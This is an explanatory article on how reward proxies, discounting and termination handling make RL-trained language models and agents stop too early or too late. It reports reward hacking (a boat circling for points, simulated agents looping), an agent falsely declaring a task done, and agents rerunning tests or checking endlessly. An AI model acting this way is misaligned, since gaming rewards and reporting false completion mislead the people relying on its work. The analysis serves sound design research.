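# Proxy reward and task-completion signals: why optimised AI systems fail to stop when the task is done

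## Reward, completion and the decision to stop

Reinforcement learning, now widely used on large language models, trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure turns the result into a number called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody can fully specify what people want from an answer, so developers use a stand-in called a reward proxy. A proxy can rate an answer accurately and still give the system no incentive to stop there. The system may then keep writing or acting after the task is done. It may also stop before the task is finished. The reward does not always cause these faults. In one well-documented case that involves no reward, a model answers correctly and then keeps writing.

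Engineers at the Chinese company Baidu encountered this failure to stop during pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large body of text. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) reports that after 200 billion further tokens of training, nearly every benchmark score rose, but the score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems with mostly short, fixed answers, fell from 47.27 to 25.14. The engineers then read the model's outputs. On a question about whether a typical person would blame a medication error for a man's death, the model reasoned its way to "So the answer is Yes." and then began a new web document, with an address and a headline about calculating expected return.

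The retrained model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Its extracted answer began with the correct one on 69.25% of 5,545 multiple-choice and other closed-answer questions, compared with 50.39% for the earlier version. But more text followed in 62.66% of those cases, up from 0.18%, and the scorer rejected most of these answers because it required an exact match. Li and colleagues traced the fault to a training setting that kept the model from learning to predict the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which a language model uses to end its output. When they reversed the setting and left the data unchanged, the score was 66.44.

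### Reward proxy, completion signal, stopping decision

Any account of such failures has to distinguish three things. The reward proxy is the score used in training to stand in for what people want. A completion signal is any evidence that the task is done, such as a passed test, a goal state or the model's own statement. The stopping decision ends the run, and it can come from the model, the surrounding program or a preset limit. In the Baidu case there was no reward proxy. The scorer's answer key could have served as a completion signal, but it was used only after the output ended, and the model often stopped hundreds of characters late.

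A model can also earn full reward for an output that it never ends. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to multiply numbers, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the number after a marker of four hash signs was the correct product and 0 otherwise. From some early starting points, the models learned to multiply but not to end the output, and kept producing tokens until they hit the maximum length. These outputs still earned the reward because the rule checked only the number. The evaluation code marked them wrong, so the runs looked like failed training until the researchers noticed the mismatch.

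Agents, meaning language models that work through tools in a loop, can also stop too early. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run from a telecoms customer-service benchmark in which the task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps, but the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps. The model called the function done(), and the surrounding program ended the run based on that false signal. Wang and colleagues score the state of the environment, the model's reports and the final outcome separately. These can disagree even when the agent succeeds, as in another run where both of its mid-task progress reports named the wrong stage.

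### The decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, whose parts Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out in a survey of the field. At each step the agent is in a state, the situation as it stands, and takes an action, which brings a reward and leads to the next state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, each weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

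G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A reward counts the same whenever it arrives if the discount factor γ is 1, but later rewards count for less if γ is below 1. The policy is trained to maximise expected return.

An episode ends when it reaches a terminal state. The sum above has no last term, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way to apply it to episodes that end, which is to treat the terminal state as an absorbing state that leads only back to itself and yields zero reward from then on. The future after stopping is then worth exactly zero. An agent that maximises reward will therefore stop only if continuing is worth no more than zero, and a reward for every further step can easily make it worth more.

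The same terms fit a language model that writes a response and an agent that uses tools, though the units differ.

| Concept | Language model writing a response | Agent using tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The instructions and the record of calls and results so far |
| Action | The next token | The next tool call or message |
| Policy | The model's probabilities for the next token | The same model, now choosing calls |
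| Reward | Usually zero until the end, then one score | Often one score at the end, such as a check of the environment |
| The episode ends with | The EOS token or the maximum length | A final message, a "done" call or a limit |

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe generation at the token level. It starts from a question and stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence (EOS) token or exhausts its budget. Each new state is the old text plus one token, so the only randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, represents the absorbing state with filler tokens. Once a sequence contains EOS, every remaining position holds a filler token with probability 1.

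When a model works as an agent, finishing a piece of text no longer ends the episode. The model writes a tool call and stops, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model starts again with that result in its context. In a run of thirty calls, the model stops thirty times, and only the last stop ends the task.

In a maze or a board game, the environment ends the episode when the agent reaches the goal, fails or runs out of steps. A language model instead ends its own output by generating the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which has a probability like any other token in its vocabulary. The length of the episode therefore "emerges from the model's own policy", as Yang and colleagues put it, and training that changes the policy can also change the length, even unintentionally.

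Tsilivis and colleagues show this in a simple task. A model reads 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. A quarter of its training examples worked out the product step by step over 50 tokens, and the rest gave only the answer. After pre-training, the model sampled long responses about as often as they appeared in the training data, but when it always took the most probable token, it gave only the answer and did no better than chance. Reinforcement learning on the correctness of the answer then raised accuracy to 100% and response length from 1 token to 50. The reward contained no term for length, but long responses were correct far more often, so rewarding correct answers made long responses more common. The extra length was useful here because the model had no other reliable way to compute the product.

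### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network, the reward model. Human annotators, or another AI system, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. The usual training formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge would prefer one response to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. The model receives one score for the whole response, with no separate score for where the response ended. Some reward models also favour longer answers.

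A reward model is also reliable only on text resembling what it learned from. The training objective therefore usually subtracts a penalty:

expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The reference model is normally the language model as it was before this stage, and β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from it. As Liu and colleagues explain, the penalty helps keep the model in the region where the reward model is accurate. It presumably also keeps the model's stopping behaviour close to that of the reference model, whether that behaviour was good or bad.

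Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs generated code against tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. Liu and colleagues drop the KL penalty because a fixed rule does not lose accuracy as the model drifts, and dropping it also saves memory and computation. Tsilivis and colleagues also omitted the penalty. It probably would not have helped their multiplication models, which were taken from early in pre-training, before they had learned to end an output.

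The discount factor, γ, usually doesn't help either. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all reinforcement learning on language models sets γ to 1, so a single reward of 1 at the end is worth 1 whether the response took 100 tokens or 1,000. With γ at 0.999, the reward counted from the first token would be about 0.91 for the shorter response and 0.37 for the longer one. Researchers have hardly explored this built-in preference for brevity.

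Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm for such rewards, samples several responses to the same prompt. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's own reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response receives that score as its credit or blame. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, tokens that follow a right answer therefore receive as much credit as the tokens that led to it. When every answer in the group is right, a response that stops after the answer and one that continues receive the same score.

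### Two ways to get the stop wrong

Whether the task is done and whether the system stops are separate facts, which makes four cases.

| | System stops | System continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | Correct stop | Over-generation |
| **Task not done** | Premature termination | Correct, as long as there is progress |

Over-generation is text or actions that come after the task is done or after progress has stopped, such as the web page after "Yes." Premature termination is ending the run while required work remains, as with the done() call at 27.5 Mbps.

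The proviso about progress matters because a system can continue without making progress. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the model had to work out a date and repeatedly wrote "that is March 5, 1973 minus 7 days" without reaching an answer. The task was unfinished, so continuing was right in principle, but the repetition was still over-generation.

It is easy to see when an output has ended, but when the task was done depends on how completion is defined. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) defines it as the first step at which a reasoning model's trial answer matches its eventual answer, whether or not that answer is right. Across five models, it finds that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after that point. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, the first sentence at which a verifier can confirm a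 correct answer, and even then does not assume that every later token is redundant. This caution is sound because the verifier has the answer key and the model does not, so it may be sensible for the model to recheck a correct answer.

Completion is easier to detect in code, because tests can check whether the task is done while the model is still writing. Solovyeva and Castor (2026) gave ten models function-writing tasks with a cap of 1,000 tokens. Correct Python solutions typically ended between the 100th and the 200th token, but one model, CodeLlama-7B, often produced around 1,000 tokens. Their method, *Babbling Suppression*, runs the tests during generation and ends the output once they pass, so both the completion signal and the decision to stop come from outside the model.

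Penalising long responses can make them shorter without making them less accurate, but it can also make training fail if the penalty is applied too early. In a variant of the product task, Tsilivis and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. When the model had already learned a shorter way to work out the answer, its responses became short and accurate. When they applied the same penalty to a model from earlier in training, which could reach the answer only by the long route, training failed.

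### What a hard limit ends

A hard limit is a cap on tokens, turns, time or money that ends a run whether or not the task is done. Reaching it is therefore not evidence that the model succeeded or failed. The multiplication models had the right product long before they reached the cap, while a model that keeps repeating one phrase about a date might be no closer to an answer even if the cap were ten times higher.

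Pardo and colleagues showed how a cap on episode length can distort learning. In their smallest example, an agent in state A can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B has no exit, and every further step there carries a penalty of 1. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to wait in A and jump at the last moment, because the episode then ends before any of B's penalties are counted. An agent that can tell how much time remains can learn this plan, but an agent without that information does best to stay in A. Their simulated hopping robot did something similar. When given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode, gaining distance just before the cut-off even though this made it fall.

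For tasks that continue past the time limit, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" proposes that the learner distinguish between two kinds of ending. It counts future rewards as zero if the environment ended the episode, but adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed if the time limit ended it. With that change, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

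A language model or agent stops either by its own decision or because it reaches a limit imposed from outside. The program that runs it has to record which happened. If the limit ended the run, the task may be finished, half finished or unrecoverable, and only inspecting the work will show which.

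## Rewards that grow with every further step

An agent that earns a small reward for each further step may collect more reward in total by delaying the end of its task, even when finishing earns a bonus. Simple arithmetic gives the smallest per-step reward that makes delay worthwhile.

### The waiting condition

Suppose an agent has done its task and can end the episode at any step for a bonus B, which it collects once. It can also wait one step, collect a small reward r, and then face the same choice again. Stopping now is worth B. Waiting one step and then stopping is worth r + γB, because the discount factor γ shrinks a bonus that arrives a step later. Waiting therefore wins when

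r + γB > B, or r > (1 − γ)B.

With γ = 0.99 and B = 10, the threshold is 0.1. An agent that earns 0.2 per step gets 10 by stopping at once and 0.2 + 9.9 = 10.1 by waiting one step. After that step it faces the same comparison, so it never stops. Continuing forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20, twice the bonus. At 0.05 per step, continuing forever is worth only 5, so the agent does best to stop at once.

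A designer can raise the bonus, but it has to exceed r / (1 − γ). For a reward of 0.2 per step, that means more than 20 at γ = 0.99 and more than 200 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 no bonus is large enough, because the agent can always collect another step's reward first without reducing the value of the bonus.

The timing of the bonus also matters. If the environment gives the agent B as soon as it reaches the goal and then lets it carry on, the agent keeps B whether or not it stops. Stopping then adds nothing, so any positive r, even 0.001, keeps the agent going. Ending the episode automatically at the goal fixes this, but an agent one step short of the goal can still gain more by hovering there if r is greater than (1 − γ)B.

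### The boat race and potential-based shaping

CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. Engineers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that it would still reflect the aim of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The agent caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players.

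Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) classifies the targets as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Without shaping, an agent that receives a reward only at the finish may wander for a long time before it receives any. But shaping rewards can also change which behaviour earns the most.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a bicycle. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by going forward and back, gaining 1 each time. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards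 the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to the form of the shaping reward and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

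F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run, these shaping rewards almost entirely cancel, because the potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards around a loop that returns to its starting state sum to zero. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road add 3 for each move forward and subtract 3 for each move back. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the shaping.

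With γ below 1, the shaping rewards over n steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and sₙ the last one. As the run gets longer, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore doesn't change which behaviour is best. In the boat race, a potential based on progress along the course would have rewarded moving forward but not circling in the lagoon.

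*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to use one safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified all the reward changes that leave the best policies in a given task unchanged.

For undiscounted tasks, Klassen gives the rule that the terminal state's potential should be zero. If an episode can end in several states and the designer gives them different potentials, the part of the shaping reward that does not cancel rewards the agent for ending in one state instead of another.

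### How imitation brings the loop back

OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one way to avoid such failures. Most people finish the race, so an agent that imitates them should too. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that an imitating agent can still end up in a loop.

Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) trains two networks, an agent and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability D that an action in a given state came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward is commonly −log(1 − D), which rises as its actions look more like the expert's. This reward is never negative, so the agent receives a small reward at every step even when it imitates the expert poorly.

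Their example has three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent can also step back from the middle to the start. Write *a* for the reward for moving from the start to the middle, and *b* for the reward for moving from the middle to the goal. The backward step earns roughly zero because the expert never takes it. An agent that copies the expert gets

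a + γb,

while an agent that goes back once before finishing gets

a + γ·0 + γ²a + γ³b.

The expert's path is better only if

a < ((1 − γ²) / γ) × b.

This is the waiting condition with a delay of two steps. At γ = 0.99, the move to the middle must earn less than about 2 percent of what the final move earns.

The discriminator's rewards are much closer together than that. The expert makes each of its two moves half the time. The looping agent makes the move to the middle in two of its four steps and the final move in one of them. For each move, the best possible discriminator divides the expert's frequency by the sum of both frequencies, which gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 for the move to the middle and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 for the final move. In base-10 logarithms, the rewards are about 0.3 and 0.477. The final move earns more because the looping agent makes it less often than the expert,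 but *a* is still 63 percent of *b* when it should be below about 2 percent. The loop returns about 1.06, which is more than the 0.77 or so from the expert's path.

Closer imitation does not remove the incentive either. If the agent matches the expert, the discriminator cannot tell them apart and gives 0.5 for both moves, so *a* equals *b*. Looping then yields more reward than finishing whenever γ + γ² exceeds 1, or γ is above about 0.618. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived the same threshold for an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none for any other. In practice, γ is close to 1, far above this threshold.

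### Survival bias and termination bias

The agent gets more reward by looping than by finishing because it receives zero reward after an episode ends. Often nobody chose that zero, and the software simply stops adding rewards. If every reward during the episode is positive, the agent does best to stay in the episode, which is called survival bias. Termination bias occurs when every reward is negative, because zero is then better and the agent does best to end the episode quickly. GAIL's other common reward, log D, is always negative and so has termination bias.

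Either bias can look like skill when it suits the task. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every input, so the agent earned the same positive reward at every step. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A moderate score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the expert.

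In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) found the same dependence on sign outside imitation learning. In one simulated task, balancing a two-jointed pole, he added a constant to the rewards to make them either all positive or all negative. When the value after the end of an episode was set to zero, one of his two algorithms scored 8,662 on average with positive rewards and 35.5 with negative ones.

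Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length. It can do so when the agent can affect the length, because the agent receives the constant more times in a longer episode. The change would then be neutral only if the agent also received the constant in the absorbing state.

Kobayashi's remedy is to set the value after any ending low, so that the agent never learns to favour failure. With this change, the same algorithm scored 9,358 using positive rewards and 8,132 using negative ones. He accepts that an agent may then reject a success it has reached and keep looking for something better. That trade-off is reasonable for keeping a pole upright, but in a task the agent is supposed to finish, it builds in a form of survival bias.

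### Giving the end a learned value

Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the discriminator learn what the end is worth. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds the absorbing state to the expert's records and the agent's, with a flag that marks it. The discriminator can then judge whether being finished looks like the expert's behaviour, and the agent collects the learned reward for as long as it stays there. If that reward is r_end per step, the final move is worth its own reward plus

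γ × r_end / (1 − γ).

An expert that finishes quickly spends a long time in the absorbing state, so an agent that loops before finishing misses some of the reward for being there.

They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. The agent without the repair failed completely when given 600 human demonstrations and the always-positive reward. DAC learned the tasks quickly, even though the demonstrations were noisy and sometimes inefficient.

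Jena and colleagues objected that many tasks can end in more than one way. A robot asked to pick up a glass may end the episode by lifting it or by breaking it. DAC uses the same absorbing state for both outcomes, and that state's reward can dominate the total. At γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies r_end by 99, so a modest r_end can outweigh any difference in reward between the last action of a success and that of a failure.

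The experiments used small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red door is open. In DistShift, the agent must cross a room without touching lava, and touching it also ends the episode. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

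| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative, log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the always-positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in every environment, as survival bias predicts. DAC did much worse in GoToDoor, but its success rate was still at least 70 percent in the other two tasks with several endings. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC, which learned only from fresh experience, whereas the original reuses old data. Termination bias was milder than their argument suggests, since the always-negative reward beat DAC in all three tasks with several endings.

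The paper's own proposal, the neutral reward in the last row, can be positive or negative. Suppose an expert action earns R and any other action earns −R. A loop of one wrong action followed by one right action then earns −R + γR, which is below zero for any γ under 1, while finishing earns R. The agent therefore cannot gain by looping or by ending the episode early with a wrong action.

This reasoning depends on the discriminator being accurate and even-handed. Early in training, the agent behaves nothing like the expert, so the discriminator easily tells them apart. If D is 0.1, the neutral reward is about −2.2, using natural logarithms. If most steps look like that, the reward is in effect always negative, and the agent does best by ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described this problem in an earlier method that uses the same formula.

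Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found results that fit this pattern. On a scale where 1 roughly matches the expert, the neutral reward scored about 0 on Hopper and on two walking robots, Ant and Walker2d, while the always-positive reward scored between 1.0 and 1.1. The two rewards did equally well on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode runs for a fixed number of steps and the agent cannot gain by ending early or late. These findings conflict less with those of Kostrikov and colleagues than Wang and Li suggest, because in most of their tasks a fall ends the episode, so an incentive to survive helps. But a positive sign was not enough by itself, since another always-positive reward, with a minimum of 1 per step, failed on Ant.

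### Testing for both biases

A researcher who tests an algorithm only on tasks that reward survival can mistake survival bias for competence. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, turns the three-state example into a pair of tests to catch this. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or leave early for a terminal state. Each step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay until the limit, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as it can. An algorithm with a built-in bias does well on one test and badly on the other.

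Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, with 15 training runs each. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three are called GAIL in the literature, so a reader who saw only that name and a score on one test could draw the wrong conclusion about the method.

They also tested a forerunner of RLHF that learns a reward from preferences between pairs of behaviour segments. Some training runs matched the expert and others did no better than random. The implementation compared segments of equal length and ignored whether a segment led to the episode ending early. In these two tasks, equal-length segments always earn the same reward, so the comparisons carried no information. The reward network therefore kept its random starting values, and chance determined whether the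 agent stayed or left.

### True ends and time limits

A time limit can also introduce the implicit zero. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step indefinitely, with γ = 0.99, so its discounted future reward is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If a training run stops at a time limit and the learner treats that as a true end, it records the last step as worth 1. If it adds the discounted value of the state it had reached, as in the correction for time limits that Pardo and colleagues proposed, it records 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

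Adding a future value at every ending would also be a mistake, because a robot that has fallen over will earn nothing more. When Kobayashi tried this on the pole-balancing task with positive rewards, one algorithm's score dropped from 5,501 to 1,031, while the other's improved slightly.

An agent may also keep going because it cannot see a deadline. Pardo and colleagues built a grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, where each move loses 1 point, standing still loses nothing and the episode lasts three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to stand still when neither goal was within reach. An agent that could not see it always headed for the nearest goal, losing points on moves even when it could not get there in time. During training it had sometimes passed through the same squares with enough time left, and those runs raised its estimate of the squares'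 value even when time was short. It kept moving without any reward for doing so because it could not tell whether a goal was still within reach.

### One reward per response

Most of this arithmetic assumes a reward at every step. With one reward per response, r is zero for each token. If γ is 1, as is usual for language models, the threshold (1 − γ)B is also zero. A model that has written a correct answer then neither gains nor loses reward by continuing, so there is no survival bias, and when it stops depends on what it learned earlier, as with the multiplication models.

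Stopping and continuing are no longer tied when further text changes the expected score. If stopping now would score S on average and continuing would score S′, then at γ = 1 continuing is better whenever S′ is above S. S′ can be higher because a reward model favours longer responses, or because the model is unsure of its answer and another check might help. The KL penalty slightly favours stopping. Over a whole response it is the sum of the expected penalties for each token, which are never negative, so a longer response is penalised more wherever the model departs from the reference model.

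A token cap again raises the question of whether a response that is cut off should count as finished. If developers give truncated responses zero reward, they penalise endless repetition, but they also penalise a model that was still making progress on a hard problem. If they score whatever answer the text already contains, the model loses no reward by running to the cap.

The waiting condition applies more directly to agents that use tools, because developers may add rewards for intermediate steps. If a coding agent earned 0.1 every time a test passed, it could keep collecting reward by rerunning the same passing test. Rewarding the change in the number of passing tests would remove that incentive at γ = 1, since rerunning a test would earn nothing, and breaking code and then fixing it would earn a net reward of zero. This is potential-based shaping with the number of passing tests as the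 potential, provided that the potential is set to zero at the end of the episode.

Penalising each turn discourages such loops but can cause termination bias. For example, an agent might need six more turns for a 20 percent chance of earning 1 point, and each turn loses it 0.05 points. Continuing has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and stopping has a reward of 0, so the agent maximises its expected reward by declaring an unfinished task done.

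## Bounded goals and doubt about whether the task is done

Giving an agent a goal that it can fully achieve is one way to avoid rewarding it for every further step. An agent told to make as many paperclips as possible never finishes. One told to make ten seems to have a clear stopping point, but it may still do better by carrying on because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded.

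### The cauldron and the paperclips

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Soares (2017), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this example in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* to introduce the problem of aligning AI with its operators' goals.

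*Task (AI goal)*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, defines the goal by giving an outcome a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one cauldron and has a deadline and a maximum utility. The broom maximises expected utility, which means it weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the plan with the highest total. Because the only utilities are 1 and 0, this is the plan most likely to fill the cauldron.

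Even when the cauldron looks full, the broom's camera might be broken or its memory corrupted. Under Cromwell's rule, a principle of probability theory, no factual claim should be given a probability of exactly 1. The broom's estimate of the probability that the cauldron is full therefore stays slightly below 1, and adding another bucket raises it a little. If a more laborious plan can always raise it further, the broom keeps working until it reaches the limit of its effort.

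Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the same argument about an agent told to make a fixed number of paperclips. In the version in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, the agent has apparently made ten paperclips but always gains more by becoming surer of the count than by doing nothing. Bostrom worries that a very capable agent would turn most of the world's resources into equipment for checking the count, a failure he calls infrastructure profusion.

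The argument depends on checks being useful as well as on the agent being uncertain. Checking the cauldron raises the chance of success only if the agent can repair a fault it finds and the check does less harm than good. If each inspection had a one in 10,000 chance of knocking the cauldron over, an agent that was already 99.99% sure of success would do better to leave it alone. A capable agent might find a safer way to check, but we can't assume that one always exists.

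A 1 p.m. deadline also helps, because nothing the broom does afterwards can change how full the cauldron was at 1 p.m. Until then, the broom still has a reason to keep pouring. A request to fill the cauldron "as soon as possible" has no cut-off, so the broom could fill it quickly and then keep acting to make sure it was full.

### What another check costs

Suppose an agent has a 0.99 chance of having succeeded, success is worth 1, and each check finds and repairs nine out of ten remaining faults. The first check raises the chance of success to 0.999 and the next to 0.9999. If there is no penalty for checking, the agent keeps checking forever. The last column shows what happens if each check carries a penalty of 0.001.

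| Checks | Chance of success | Gain from the last check | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9979 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99699 |

The agent makes the first check because it gains 0.009 against a penalty of 0.001, then stops because a second check would gain only 0.0009.

A designer has to choose the penalty for each check. If it is set at 0.02, the agent skips even the first check and accepts a 1% chance of failure. If it is set a thousand times too low, at 0.000001, the agent makes four checks instead of one. The error adds only three checks because each check greatly reduces the chance of failure. If the chance of failure instead fell slowly with each check, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, then 1 in 300, and so on, the agent would make two checks at the intended penalty and 99 at the mistaken one.

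How much an agent checks depends on the reward for success relative to the penalty for each check. An agent that gets 1,000 for success and loses 0.001 per check behaves exactly like one that gets 1 and loses 0.000001. A larger reward for success therefore justifies more checking, because the same remaining doubt puts more reward at risk. This differs from the case where an agent is rewarded for every further step, in which a larger bonus for finishing could make a discounting agent stop.

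Discounting can also discourage checking if the agent collects its reward only when it stops. At γ = 0.99, stopping now is worth 0.99, while checking once and then stopping is worth 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989, so the agent doesn't check. The loss from delay grows with the value of success, so a larger bonus cannot outweigh it. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, delay causes no such loss.

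A penalty per check also covers only what the designer thought to include. If the designer penalises the broom for using time and water but not for damaging the floor, the broom may flood the workshop and incur only a small penalty. An agent with too little doubt, on the other hand, may stop too early. If it believes its chance of success is 0.9999 when the true figure is 0.9, it will skip a check that would have raised the true figure to 0.99.

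### Satisficing thresholds

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. Arbital gives the broom a threshold of 0.95, so any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron is acceptable. The agent in the table can then stop before its first check. It doesn't rank one acceptable plan above another, so it no longer has an endless series of better plans to pursue.

The threshold allows the broom to stop but doesn't require it to. According to Arbital, flooding the whole workshop also meets it. A designer could tell the broom to choose the acceptable plan with the lowest penalty, but then somebody has to set the penalties again. The article also warns that a component of the agent could keep optimising after the main goal is met, for example by trying to maximise memory efficiency.

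Another weakness is that a satisficer could meet its threshold by building an agent that maximises the chance of a full cauldron, or by rewriting itself as one. The rule doesn't penalise such plans, but whether a satisficer would choose one depends on how it searches for plans.

A threshold can also be too low or too high. At 0.95, the agent may stop with a one in twenty chance of failure that a quick check would have reduced. If the best available plan has only a 0.9 chance of success, no plan meets the threshold, and the rule doesn't determine what the agent does.

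### Quantilizers and aspirations

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the quantilizer, a design by MIRI research fellow Jessica Taylor. Her example of a dangerous agent is one told to make money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as what people do when given the same task. It ranks these actions by expected utility, then chooses at random from the top fraction, q, in proportion to how common each action is in the base distribution.

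With q = 0.1, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one person in 10,000 would flood the workshop, the chance that the quantilizer does so is at most one in 1,000. The limit is less reassuring for smaller, more common excesses. If one person in twenty pours an unnecessary extra bucket, and this ranks highest because it slightly raises the chance of success, all of those people fall within the top tenth and the quantilizer pours an extra bucket half the time. It never pours a hundred extra buckets unless somebody in the base distribution does.

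Developers do something similar when they sample ten responses from a language model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. This makes no response more than ten times as likely as before. If 2% of the model's responses continued past the answer and the reward model always scored those highest, about 18% of the chosen responses would continue past the answer.

The limit also weakens over a long task. An agent that quantilises three steps separately at q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely. *When to use quantilization* adds that the method beats simply imitating people only when some fairly common actions do much better than the rest.

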